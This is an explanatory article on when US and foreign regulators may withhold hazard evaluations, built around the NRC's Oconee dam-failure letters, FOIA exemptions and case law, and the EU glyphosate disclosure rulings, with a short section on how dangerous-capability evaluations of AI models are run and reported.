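# Disclosure of Confidential Regulatory Evaluations of Hazards: When Withholding Safety Findings Is Justified

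## What is a confidential hazard evaluation, and who decides whether the public sees it?

A hazard evaluation is a regulator's or developer's written assessment of how likely a danger is, how bad it would be and whether existing protections are enough. Agencies that oversee reactors, dams, medicines and aircraft write them routinely, and governments and companies now write them about artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. Many are public. An evaluation is confidential when someone withholds all or part of it from the public, usually on the ground that an attacker could use the contents or that a company would lose a commercial secret. In the United States, the main legal route to such records is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agencies' records but allows the agencies to refuse on nine numbered grounds, called exemptions.

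### A letter about a flood wall

On 15 August 2008 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, wrote to Duke Energy, the owner of the three-reactor Oconee plant in South Carolina, downstream of the Jocassee Dam. Jeffrey Mitman, a former NRC risk analyst, quotes the letter in *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (2021). NRC staff noted that 5-foot walls protected the building housing the plant's backup shutdown equipment, and that an earlier study had put the flood after a dam failure at 12.5 to 16.8 feet. They asked Duke to explain why its safety case left out such a flood, and what would happen to the reactors if the water disabled that building while the plant had no alternating current. The letter was formally a request for information and not yet a finding that the plant was unsafe, but any reader could see from its figures that the flood would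 rise well above the walls. In a follow-up of April 2009 the staff called a dam failure "a credible event".

People living near the plant could not read either letter until redacted copies became public on 7 January 2013, according to the NRC's listing, *FOIA/PA-2012-0127* (2013). The agency had marked the first letter "Official Use Only – Security-Related Information". But a public inspection report from April 2006 had already disclosed the mismatch between the height of the wall and the height of the water, as NRC engineer Lawrence Criscione pointed out in *Guidance on Providing OUO to Congress* (2012).

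The flood heights came from a 1992 study by Duke for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams, and the NRC also depended on Duke for the newer flood analyses. On the day the letter went out, Mike Franovich of the NRC told colleagues in *Letter faxed to Duke* (2008) that Duke had been arguing to senior managers that the event was improbable. According to Mitman, Duke formally replied that a fair-weather collapse of the dam was not credible and that the 1992 study was a worst case drawn up for emergency planning.

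The NRC staff disagreed over how to handle the danger. Melanie Galloway, deputy director of the risk assessment division, refused to endorse the follow-up letter. In a statement filed under the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, a procedure for recording dissent, she objected that the letter did not require Duke to analyse the flood in a way that would let the agency conclude "with high confidence" that the public had adequate protection. Her supervisor thought sending the letter was more important than settling her remaining points first. Her statement carried the same marking as the letter, so outsiders could not see the danger or the disagreement.

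In a ruling on one of Criscione's requests, the NRC (2013) explained that it was withholding details because it reasonably believed they could help terrorists or saboteurs. Criscione thought the security label did not fit the 2008 letter, because the letter was entirely about safety and the word "security" appeared only in the marking.

Outsiders obtained the records in several ways. Paul Koberstein requested the letters under FOIA. Inside the agency, Richard Perkins, lead author of a 2011 staff report on dam failures upstream of nuclear plants, complained to the NRC's Inspector General that the agency was improperly withholding information about the hazard. *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?* (Lochbaum, 2012) describes his allegation. The complaint made Perkins a whistleblower, an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to an authority, a legislature or the public. Public Employees for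 Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports whistleblowers, sued for the staff report and obtained it, as PEER announced in *Flood Risk to Reactors Underestimated and Unaddressed*.

Years later, two intervener groups (outside organisations that join a licensing proceeding, or sue to challenge a regulator or obtain its records) used the released papers. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club submitted Mitman's report when Duke applied to run Oconee for another twenty years. Some of his key evidence came from FOIA requests by Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists. By then the NRC considered the matter closed. It had found Duke's completed modifications adequate in June 2016, according to *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2016), though Mitman could find no record that Duke had built protection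 to the depth the agency required in 2011.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Four separate mechanisms keep hazard evaluations from the public. They differ in who applies them and in what happens when somebody requests the record. The terms "secret" and "classified" are usually inaccurate for these documents.

Classification is the strictest kind of restriction. Officials classify information under an executive order because its release could damage national security, and sharing it without authority can be a crime. The NRC did not claim that any of the Oconee letters was classified. Congress can also restrict information by statute, which is similar to classification but legally distinct. The Atomic Energy Act, for instance, bars disclosure of an unclassified category called Safeguards Information.

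A sensitivity marking such as "Official Use Only" is much weaker in law. It restricts how staff handle an unclassified record, but the agency still needs a FOIA exemption to withhold the record from a requester. The marking can still have a strong effect on what employees disclose. The NRC did not require its staff to mark which paragraphs of such a document were sensitive, so Criscione paraphrased a letter the agency had sent Duke in June 2010 because he thought quoting it could get him accused of releasing protected information. He also thought the agency's guidance could lead employees to believe they were not allowed to show marked records to Congress.

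Companies make the initial claim that information is confidential business information by marking what they submit to an agency. FOIA protects trade secrets and commercial or financial information. Duke Energy marked its slides for a closed meeting with the NRC as withheld under 10 CFR 2.390, the agency's rule on keeping submissions from the public. That marking does not establish the legal ground for withholding, because the rule also covers information about a plant's physical protection. For one set of Duke's closed-meeting slides, from May 2009, the NRC eventually relied on an exemption for danger to life or physical safety and made no commercial claim.

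The last mechanism is non-publication, where nobody posts the record and nobody has to give a reason until someone asks. In February 2010 an NRC official, George Wilson, wrote an informal memo urging the agency to treat flooding from dam failures as an issue for many plants. According to Criscione, who neither agreed nor disagreed with the criticism, colleagues found the memo "sensational" and kept it from the public by never making it an official agency record, so it needed no stamp restricting its release. A requester can hardly ask for a memo that no index lists. Documents that private firms write for themselves also normally go unpublished, because FOIA does not cover records held by private businesses, Congress or the federal courts, according to the Department of Justice's guide for requesters.

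### How a FOIA request runs

Two requests show the sequence. Koberstein's January 2012 request concerned the Oconee letters. On 7 August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent the Commerce Department and other federal offices its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which sought the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The White House said it had completed the framework but declined to publish it.

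Any person can request records by describing them. Protect Democracy asked for the full text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The agency has twenty business days to respond. A requester can ask for faster processing by showing a "compelling need". For an organisation that mainly disseminates information, this means an urgency to inform the public about government activity. Commerce's rules give it ten calendar days to decide whether to grant faster processing. Agencies do not always meet these deadlines in practice, and Koberstein, for example, waited eleven months.

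The law then requires the agency to make reasonable efforts to search for the records. Protect Democracy also requested the search terms and the list of places searched, which was sensible because a requester can't otherwise tell whether the records don't exist or the search was poor. According to the textbook chapter *Appeal process*, a reply that the agency found nothing counts as an adverse decision.

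Officials then check the records they found against the nine exemptions. Since 2016 the Act has also contained a "foreseeable harm" standard. As the Department of Justice explains, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release. A refusal seldom covers a whole document, because the duty of segregability requires the agency to remove the exempt passages and release the rest.

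The NRC answered Koberstein's request in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, dated 26 December 2012. The agency released a four-page interim reply from Duke in full and five other records, including both NRC letters, with redactions. It named Eric Leeds, the director of its reactor office, as the official responsible for the denial and gave Koberstein 30 days to appeal.

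An appeal goes to a more senior official of the same agency. Criscione filed one in February 2013 over the NRC's communication plan for the 2008 letter. He argued that the blacked-out text concerned natural disasters and engineering flaws and had nothing to do with terrorism. Two months later the NRC released more of one attachment, withheld the rest, and told him the decision was final and he could go to court.

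A federal district court can order an agency to produce records it has improperly withheld, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations*. Because the person suing has not seen the disputed text, courts use a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 appeals court case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The agency lists and describes each withheld record or passage and gives the exemption and the reason, so that the judge can review the withholding and the requester can contest it. Koberstein's list had only titles, dates, page counts and exemption numbers, so he could not have told from it why a given line was redacted. Agencies normally produce the index during a lawsuit, although Protect Democracy asked for one at the outset. Many requesters never reach that stage because litigation is slow and expensive.

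### Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as breaking into a practice network or solving the problems a laboratory worker would face in the process. They generally try to find the most the model can do, so they give it tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes they switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, because refusals would hide its abilities. Some also run trials comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who have only ordinary sources. The developer may run the tests itself or give a government institute or an outside contractor access, often before release.

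The resulting report is a hazard evaluation in the same sense as the Oconee letter. A full report identifies the model version and the access the testers had, describes the tasks and the scoring, and gives success rates, preferably beside those of human experts. It should also cover how hard the testers pushed the model, how well the safeguards held, and whether the testers judge that the model has crossed a danger threshold fixed in advance. The report draws on transcripts of what the model did. Some of this material is much more sensitive than the rest. The verdict that a model crossed a threshold gives an attacker little information, while the transcript of a successful intrusion may amount to instructions for repeating it. Protect Democracy asked for the rules of the government's review and the names of the participants, not for test results of this kind.

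### The question

Oconee shows why four questions need separate answers: which parts of a safety finding may be withheld, from whom, for how long, and who checks the decision.

The public version of the 2011 staff report, Perkins, Bensi and colleagues' *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding*, contains redactions that the NRC coordinated with three other federal bodies. According to Criscione, the deleted passages included the estimated yearly chance that the dam would fail, which was based entirely on natural causes and construction flaws. They also included any indication of how close a dam stood to a plant, which an online map would show.

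Information was withheld from people inside the NRC as well as from the public. Criscione reports that the reactor office pressed the report's authors to drop Duke's timeline of core damage even from the internal version, which the NRC's own screening panel read.

It is harder to judge how long withholding stays justified. Criscione thought the agency's guidance favoured withholding in 2007, but he objected to five more years of it without, as far as he knew, any proper study of whether an attack on the dam was a real threat. Records also don't reliably become public with time. His email to the NRC's chairman, *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station* (2012), had long been public when, in November 2024, NRC staff identified possible "Critical Electric Infrastructure Information" in it, a designation defined by FERC. The original is now non-public, and readers get a redacted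 version.

Most reviews of the NRC's decisions to withhold documents took place within the NRC. The agency named one of its office directors as responsible for the refusal to Koberstein, and a more senior NRC official ruled on Criscione's appeal. Such a dispute went outside the agency only through a lawsuit. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal body that receives whistleblowers' disclosures, also relied on the NRC. When it took up an allegation in April 2016 that the NRC had failed to make Oconee and 18 other plants guard against dam failures, it asked the NRC chairman to investigate and report back.

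## On what legal grounds can a US regulator withhold a finding about a hazard?

A US regulator can withhold a finding about a hazard only if it fits one of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). None of them covers hazards as such, and Congress wrote most of them for other kinds of records. Five matter for hazard evaluations: Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (secrecy under another statute), Exemption 4 (confidential business information), Exemption 5 (internal deliberation) and Exemption 7(F) (law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone). These exemptions protect the material around a finding, such as company data, staff advice and drawings, much better than they protect the finding itself.

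### Exemption 1: classified records

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. To classify a record under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that its release could do to national security. The order allows officials to classify information on subjects such as the vulnerabilities of infrastructure and the government's programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials. A study of how saboteurs could disable a reactor would easily qualify for classification.

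In the Supreme Court's *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the government may generally classify a record after someone has requested it. An agency can therefore wait for a request before deciding whether the danger of releasing a hazard evaluation outweighs the drawbacks of classifying it. Those drawbacks are considerable, since nobody without a security clearance can use a classified evaluation, and that will usually rule out local emergency planners and many of a plant's own engineers.

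The exemption is weakest for dangers that involve no enemy. A badly built dam threatens the people below it, but that threat is hard to describe as damage to national security. The order also forbids officials to classify a record to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. A requester will seldom prove such a motive, though, because courts rarely second-guess officials' predictions about national security.

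### Exemption 3: another statute

Exemption 3 applies when another statute exempts the record from disclosure. The Department of Justice divides the qualifying statutes into those that require withholding and those that set criteria for withholding or name the types of record to be withheld. A judge decides only whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls under it. Nobody weighs the harm of release against the public's interest in the particular record unless the statute calls for it.

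Congress used this method in 2015 for Critical Electric Infrastructure Information, which NRC staff later identified in Criscione's email. Under that law, a designation lasts up to five years unless officials renew it, an unusually short period among the grounds in this section. The Atomic Energy Act's restriction on Safeguards Information also works through Exemption 3.

An agency can rely on Exemption 3 only if Congress has passed a statute that covers the information. The agency cannot create this ground by stamping a document or issuing its own regulation, and it cannot use a statute about security plans to withhold a finding about the weather.

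### Exemption 4: information from companies

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or ...". Companies count as persons. Much of the litigation has been about the word "confidential", which the Act does not define, and one of the leading cases involved nuclear safety reports.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, the companies that operate American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit to which they all belonged. INPO gathered candid comments from plant employees about events at their plants, analysed them and circulated the resulting reports within the industry. It also gave the reports to the NRC, on the understanding that the agency would not pass them on without INPO's consent. Judge Edwards dated this arrangement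 to 1982 in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, an earlier ruling in the same dispute. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under FOIA, and the NRC refused.

Courts were then using a test from *National Parks v. Morton*, a 1974 case about the accounts of national park concession holders. Under that test, commercial information was confidential if its release was likely to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC relied on the risk to future information but had trouble proving it. As the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts, a district court twice ruled for the agency, and appeals panels twice sent the case back for better evidence that disclosure would impair the reports.

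The full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then reheard the case and changed the test by seven votes to four. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (Buckley, 1992) kept the 1974 test for information that a company must give the government. Information that a company supplies voluntarily became confidential if it was the kind the company would not customarily release to the public. The majority reasoned that the government's interest is mainly in continuing to receive voluntary information, and in keeping compulsory information reliable. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993.

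The NRC and INPO had failed to convince the panels that secrecy improved the safety reports, and the new rule no longer required them to prove it. The rule also gave the NRC considerable control over the outcome. The agency had general authority to compel such information, as the Department of Justice noted, so it could affect a report's legal status by choosing to accept it as a voluntary submission instead of requiring it.

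GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a review by Congress's audit office, had already shown that the public was missing safety information. On about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC issued no public notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had alerted the industry in reports that were not public.

Courts applied the competitive-harm test to compulsory submissions until a dispute over food-stamp data. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture for the annual food-stamp sales of every participating store. Witnesses testified that rivals could use the figures to choose sites and win customers. The trial judge accepted that release could cause some competitive harm, but did not accept that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the data. The department did not appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association,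 appealed instead.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Gorsuch (2019), writing for the Supreme Court, reversed the disclosure order. He examined what "confidential" ordinarily meant when Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and found no requirement of substantial competitive harm in dictionaries or early cases. He held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The three justices who dissented in part would have required proof of some harm.

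A flood study that a regulator orders a company to produce can therefore be just as confidential as one the company volunteers. But the exemption covers only commercial or financial information from outside the government, so it doesn't protect an agency's own conclusions, even when they are based on company data, though the agency may still redact data that the conclusions would reveal. A company that has published its figures elsewhere can't call them confidential. Gorsuch also left open whether private information loses its protection when the government gives no assurance of privacy. If it does lose protection, a regulator could keep the ability to release safety data by not promising secrecy when it asks for them.

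### Exemption 5: staff advice

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. It includes the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions and advice that staff give before the agency makes a decision. The usual justification is that staff would be less frank if they expected their advice to be published.

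The privilege can cover a warning of serious danger. PEER, the group that sued for the NRC's staff report on dam failures, also requested records about the Amistad and Falcon dams on the Rio Grande. The US Section of the International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), which manages the dams for the American side, withheld an expert panel's report on possible structural defects in Amistad's foundation and embankment. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *PEER v. IBWC* (Kavanaugh, 2014) called the report plainly deliberative.

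But PEER argued that officials of Mexico's National Water Commission had helped to write it, and a foreign body is not an "agency" under the Act. Courts extend the exemption to outside consultants with no interests of their own to promote. Whether a foreign government could be such a consultant was a new question, and Kavanaugh sent the case back to establish whether the Mexican officials had helped at all. Access to the report thus depended on who had written it, not on how serious the dam's defects were.

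The Supreme Court upheld a similar refusal in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). Staff at two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions concluding that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water was likely to jeopardise protected species. The regulator changed the rule, and the drafts never became final. The Court allowed the agencies to withhold the drafts because the agencies' decision-makers had not adopted them as official positions.

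This exemption protects opinions more than facts. An agency normally has to release facts that it can separate from the advice around them. It also loses the privilege for an opinion that it adopts as its own position. Since 2016, it has not been able to claim the privilege for records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

### Exemption 7(F): danger to life

Until 2011, agencies had an easier way to withhold security information. Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", such as rules on parking and sick leave. In a 1981 case about a manual on surveillance techniques, the D.C. Circuit extended the exemption to mainly internal records whose release would create a significant risk of helping people evade the law. Lawyers called this extension "High 2".

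Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the Navy for data on explosives at a local base. The records gave the safe distances between munitions stores, and the maps showed the effects of hypothetical explosions. The Navy refused under Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers records related solely to an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices", saying that release would threaten the security of the base and the surrounding community. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that the records would show an attacker the best targets. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that "personnel" means human resources and that maps of explosions have nothing to do with it. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in secrecy but said it could rely on Exemptions 1, 3 or 7 or ask Congress for a new one.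 Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, would have kept three decades of settled practice.

Justice Samuel Alito set out the most promising replacement, Exemption 7(F), in a concurring opinion. It covers records "compiled for law enforcement purposes" whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". The exemption protected only law enforcement personnel until Congress widened it in 1986. Alito thought agencies could usually show danger easily but would have more trouble showing a law enforcement purpose, which he read to include preventing crime and keeping places secure. In his view, a building plan that architects drew up for ordinary reasons could qualify if the agency later gave it to law enforcement officers for security purposes.

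The IBWC used this ground to withhold its inundation maps, which show the areas and populations that water would reach if the dams broke, and how soon. It had first claimed Exemption 2 but switched after the *Milner* decision. Kavanaugh adopted Alito's reading. Because the maps helped police keep order in an emergency and helped prevent attacks, the agency had compiled them for law enforcement, even if it also had other purposes.

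Kavanaugh held that an agency need only show a reasonable estimate that someone could misuse the information to cause danger. The court had some concrete evidence, a Department of Homeland Security alert about an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam, but he said an agency doesn't need such evidence in every case. He expected that agencies that met the law enforcement requirement could ordinarily withhold blueprints, maps and emergency plans for critical infrastructure.

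Courts have also applied the exemption to technical details that could help someone cause harm. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(F)*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, lists an FBI laboratory's description of a home-made machine gun and videos of ballistics tests. According to the chapter, under this exemption, unlike the privacy exemptions, courts do not weigh the danger against the public's interest in disclosure.

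That is a serious limitation for an inundation map, because the people it could endanger are the ones who need it to find out whether they live in the water's path. PEER complained that the agency had withheld more than 75 maps although it acknowledged external reviews showing that both dams were in "urgent" need of repair. Under 7(F), that need for repair gives a requester no legal argument for release.

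The exemption's weak point is still its requirement of a law enforcement purpose. The government must prove that purpose, and judges are supposed to be sceptical when law enforcement is only part of an agency's work. A study of how a dam would behave in an earthquake has no obvious connection with crime. The NRC avoids this problem by interpreting the requirement more broadly than Kavanaugh needed to. When it refused to give Criscione a diagram of the Jocassee Dam, the NRC (2014) argued that its staff had compiled the diagram while analysing a licensee's compliance with safety regulations. Courts count civil and regulatory enforcement as law enforcement. But if every analysis of compliance qualifies, so will almost anything a safety regulator writes about a plant, and the agency will only have to show that disclosure could be dangerous, which is easier to prove.

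### The NRC's own labels

The NRC has its own categories of sensitive information, but it can withhold that information from a FOIA requester only under one of FOIA's exemptions.

The legal basis for withholding is firmest for Safeguards Information. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Commission restrict disclosure of details of a plant's security plans, procedures and equipment, and the location of certain equipment vital to safety. This would cover a guard schedule but not the height of a flood. The Commission must first determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely, and it must apply the minimum restrictions needed. People who disclose the information without authority face civil or criminal penalties.

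The regulation 10 CFR 2.390 governs which records the NRC makes public, and its exceptions largely repeat the FOIA exemptions. A company that marks a submission as confidential must also file an affidavit explaining, among other things, whether it has kept the information private and what commercial harm release would do. Even if the claim is sound, the Commission can weigh it against the public's right to know the basis for a proposed decision. The rule also treats correspondence about a plant's physical protection as commercial or financial information, so the NRC can handle a security matter as a business secret even when the information has no value to competitors.

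Sensitivity markings have the least legal force. "Official Use Only" was one of the labels the NRC grouped under Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information. In 2022 the agency moved to Controlled Unclassified Information, a government-wide system created by a 2010 executive order to replace the many labels agencies had invented. An official can now apply the marking only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting the information. Older records may still carry the old stamp.

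### The foreseeable-harm rule

For most of FOIA's history, an agency could refuse a request by showing that the record fell under an exemption. Since President Obama signed the foreseeable-harm rule into law on 30 June 2016, the agency must also foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects. The rule does not apply to Exemption 3.

The D.C. Circuit enforced the requirement in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a case about FBI agents who impersonated journalists. The government claimed in general terms that disclosure would discourage frank discussion, but the court required a concrete explanation of how releasing these particular kinds of record would harm the agency's deliberations. It found enough to justify withholding emails among the FBI's leaders about the tactic, but not draft reports by the Justice Department's inspector general.

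For Exemption 4, the rule has restored something close to the harm requirement that the Supreme Court removed in 2019. The justices did not apply the rule in that case because the newspaper had made its request before the 2016 law. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a dispute over trial records for a muscular dystrophy drug, the federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information. An agency must therefore foresee harm to those interests beyond the loss of secrecy itself. The court found such harm and let the agency withhold the records. In 2019, by contrast, a federal judge in California had treated the loss of confidentiality as harm in itself.

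The rule adds little to Exemptions 1 and 7(F), because an agency already has to predict harm in order to use them.

### An invented letter

In a fictional example, engineers at a federal safety agency write to the agency's licensing director about an ammonia depot on a tidal river.

> A 4-metre storm surge would flood the compressor building and stop the refrigeration of the tanks. The existing wall is 3 metres high. According to the operator's report of 3 March, the backup compressors fail to start one time in forty and would cost $6 million to replace. We recommend closing the depot until the operator raises the wall. One of us would accept a temporary barrier. The attached drawing shows the compressor building, its power cables and the service gate, which has no guard at night.

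The finding about the wall is the hardest part to withhold. The engineers reached it themselves, so Exemption 4 doesn't cover it unless it would reveal the operator's confidential data. Exemption 5 might protect their judgement about the flood while the director is still deciding what to do, but not the height of the wall, which is a fact. That protection ends if the director adopts the finding as the agency's position.

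The agency would probably also invoke Exemption 7(F), arguing that its staff compiled the analysis to check compliance and that an attacker could learn what happens when the refrigeration stops. A judge who accepted the NRC's broad reading of "law enforcement" might agree. The claim looks much weaker under Alito's reading, because the engineers were studying a storm, not trying to prevent a crime.

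Exemption 4 applies to the compressor data if the operator keeps such figures private and gave them to the agency in confidence. The replacement cost is plainly commercial. The failure rate is probably commercial too, but under the New York court's approach the agency would have to explain what business harm releasing it would cause.

The recommendation to close the depot and the disagreement over a temporary barrier are typical of what Exemption 5 covers. The agency would still have to explain why releasing this exchange would make its engineers less frank. If it sent the whole letter to the operator, it would probably lose the exemption, since the advice would no longer be internal.

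The drawing falls most easily under 7(F), especially if the agency uses it to plan the site's security. At a nuclear plant, the detail about the unguarded gate could also be Safeguards Information, which would bring in Exemption 3. Exemption 1 would apply only if an official classified part of the letter and could describe the damage that disclosing it would do to national security. Because the agency can easily separate the drawing from the rest of the letter, a good reason to withhold the drawing would not justify withholding the height of the wall.

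## Which laws require disclosure of hazard findings even when they are confidential?

Most FOIA exemptions don't consider public safety, so an agency can often withhold a finding even when people urgently need the warning. Some other laws favour disclosure more strongly. The US Toxic Substances Control Act removes commercial protection from most health and safety studies of industrial chemicals. Britain requires officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest, and Canada allows them to. The European Union also has a weighing test, but its law decides in advance in favour of disclosing information about emissions into the environment. These laws work best against commercial secrecy, and most offer much less help when a government argues that release would assist an attacker.

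### Chemical safety studies in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets companies claim confidentiality for information they give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Section 14(b) removes most of that protection from health and safety studies submitted under the Act. It covers studies of chemicals that a company has offered for commercial distribution, and of chemicals that the Act requires companies to test or to notify EPA about in advance. The Act defines these studies broadly, to include toxicology, research on workplace exposure and the underlying data.

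When someone requests such a study under FOIA, EPA may not withhold it under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. The requester doesn't have to show that the chemical is dangerous or that the public's interest outweighs the company's loss, because Congress decided in favor of disclosure for the whole class of studies.

The Act still protects details that would reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, and the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. Since 2016 it has expressly covered formulas and molecular structures that would reveal a process. A released study may therefore describe tumours in rats without identifying the exact substance, so a worker may be unable to tell from the study whether she handles it.

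Under other parts of section 14, EPA must disclose even confidential information if it determines, without considering costs, that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Doctors, nurses and first responders can get confidential details in an emergency, although the company may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Many confidentiality claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Congress thus set separate rules for what EPA may withhold, from whom and for how long, which FOIA's exemptions rarely do.

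### Weighing tests in Britain and Canada

Most exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 are "qualified", meaning that a public authority may rely on them only if the public interest in maintaining the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must release the information. The exemptions for commercial interests, danger to someone's health or safety, and national security are among those that are qualified. A British authority would therefore have to weigh the public interest in releasing a dam's inundation map, whereas a US agency that satisfies Exemption 7(F) can withhold the map without doing so.

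Some British exemptions are absolute, including the one for information from the intelligence agencies. For the rest, a requester can take a refusal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal. Ministers can sometimes overrule the Commissioner. This process costs the requester much less than an American lawsuit.

Canada's override is narrower. Section 20 of its Access to Information Act protects confidential information from companies, but section 20(6) allows, without requiring, the head of a government institution to release it in the interest of public health, public safety or environmental protection. That interest must clearly outweigh the company's financial loss and any harm to its competitive position or to the security of its structures, networks or systems. A close case therefore favours secrecy in Canada, but disclosure in Britain. The override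 doesn't cover trade secrets, but it does cover what companies tell the government in confidence about the vulnerabilities of their buildings and networks for emergency planning, which few disclosure laws cover.

Section 20(2) bars a government institution from using the protections for company information to withhold the results of product or environmental tests that it carried out or commissioned, unless it did the tests for someone else for a fee.

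When officials weigh disclosure against confidentiality, they can consider how serious a hazard is, but the requester has to argue for the importance of a record that only the officials have read.

### The EU's emissions rule

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, requires EU institutions to refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The exceptions for public security and defence have no such public-interest override.

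A 2006 regulation adds a special rule for environmental information. The regulation implements the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on the public's right to such information. Under Article 6(1), an overriding public interest "shall be deemed to exist" when the requested information "relates to emissions into the environment". An institution therefore can't withhold that information to protect a company's commercial interests, however much the company would lose from disclosure.

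Much therefore depends on what "relates to" means. In two rulings of November 2016, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that information on emissions includes the nature and effects of a pesticide's release into air, water or soil, or onto plants. This covers actual releases and those foreseeable under realistic conditions of use, as well as information that would let the public check whether a regulator had assessed them correctly. But the court also held that a link to emissions, even a direct one, is not enough, because companies would then have almost no protection left.

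### The glyphosate judgments

Glyphosate is one of the most widely used weedkillers in the EU. In April 2014, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was helping to review its approval, Brussels resident Anthony Tweedale asked the agency for two unpublished toxicity studies. The General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019) explains how regulators had used them.

In both studies, dated 1991 and 1996, laboratories fed pregnant rabbits high doses of glyphosate by tube and looked for harm to the mothers and foetuses. From the results, regulators took 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day as the highest dose with no observed harm. They divided this by a safety factor of 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, up from 0.3. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, the acceptable amount rose from 21 to 35 milligrams a day, based on two studies that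 outsiders could not read. Tweedale argued that outsiders could not judge whether the studies were reliable because the public summaries were missing or gave no details of the methods or results.

EFSA consulted the studies' owners and refused disclosure. It thought disclosure would reveal the owners' scientific know-how and commercial strategy, including how they put together an application. It also thought the public version of the official assessment report had already satisfied the public's interest in glyphosate's safety. In October 2017, three years into the lawsuit, EFSA released the raw data and the tables and figures of findings, but still withheld the descriptions of materials and methods, the protocols and the laboratories' certification.

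Four members of the European Parliament brought the other case, the General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA said the conclusions differed partly because it had considered studies the cancer agency had not assessed. Some of these were unpublished, so other scientists couldn't check the explanation.

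The members first asked for everything EFSA had used in its review, about 1,500 studies, and then narrowed the request to cancer, which left 75 unpublished studies. EFSA again released raw data and findings but withheld the sections on methods, results and discussion. It argued that the owners had invested heavily in the studies and that critics could check its work from what it had released. The members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, all on rats or mice. The pesticide companies Monsanto and Cheminova joined the case on EFSA's side.

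EFSA made much the same arguments in both lawsuits and lost both on 7 March 2019. It first denied that the studies concerned real emissions. The General Court answered that farmers release glyphosate deliberately, that it had been on the EU's approved list since 2002 and that its residues were present in plants, water and food.

The agency also argued that the studies identified dangerous properties and did not measure or set emission levels. But the public's right extends to the effects of emissions, and the court thought people needed the studies to understand how glyphosate could affect their health.

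EFSA's best argument was about the doses, which were much higher than the amounts of glyphosate people receive. In 2016 the Court of Justice had excluded tests of doses significantly above the authorised maximum, since nobody would encounter such doses in normal use. The General Court replied that a study's purpose mattered more than its conditions. Regulators had used the rabbit studies to set a safe limit for people, so EFSA could hardly claim that they were unrelated to human exposure. This reasoning is convincing for a study that supports a limit or an approval, but companies could still argue that some other high-dose test had a different purpose.

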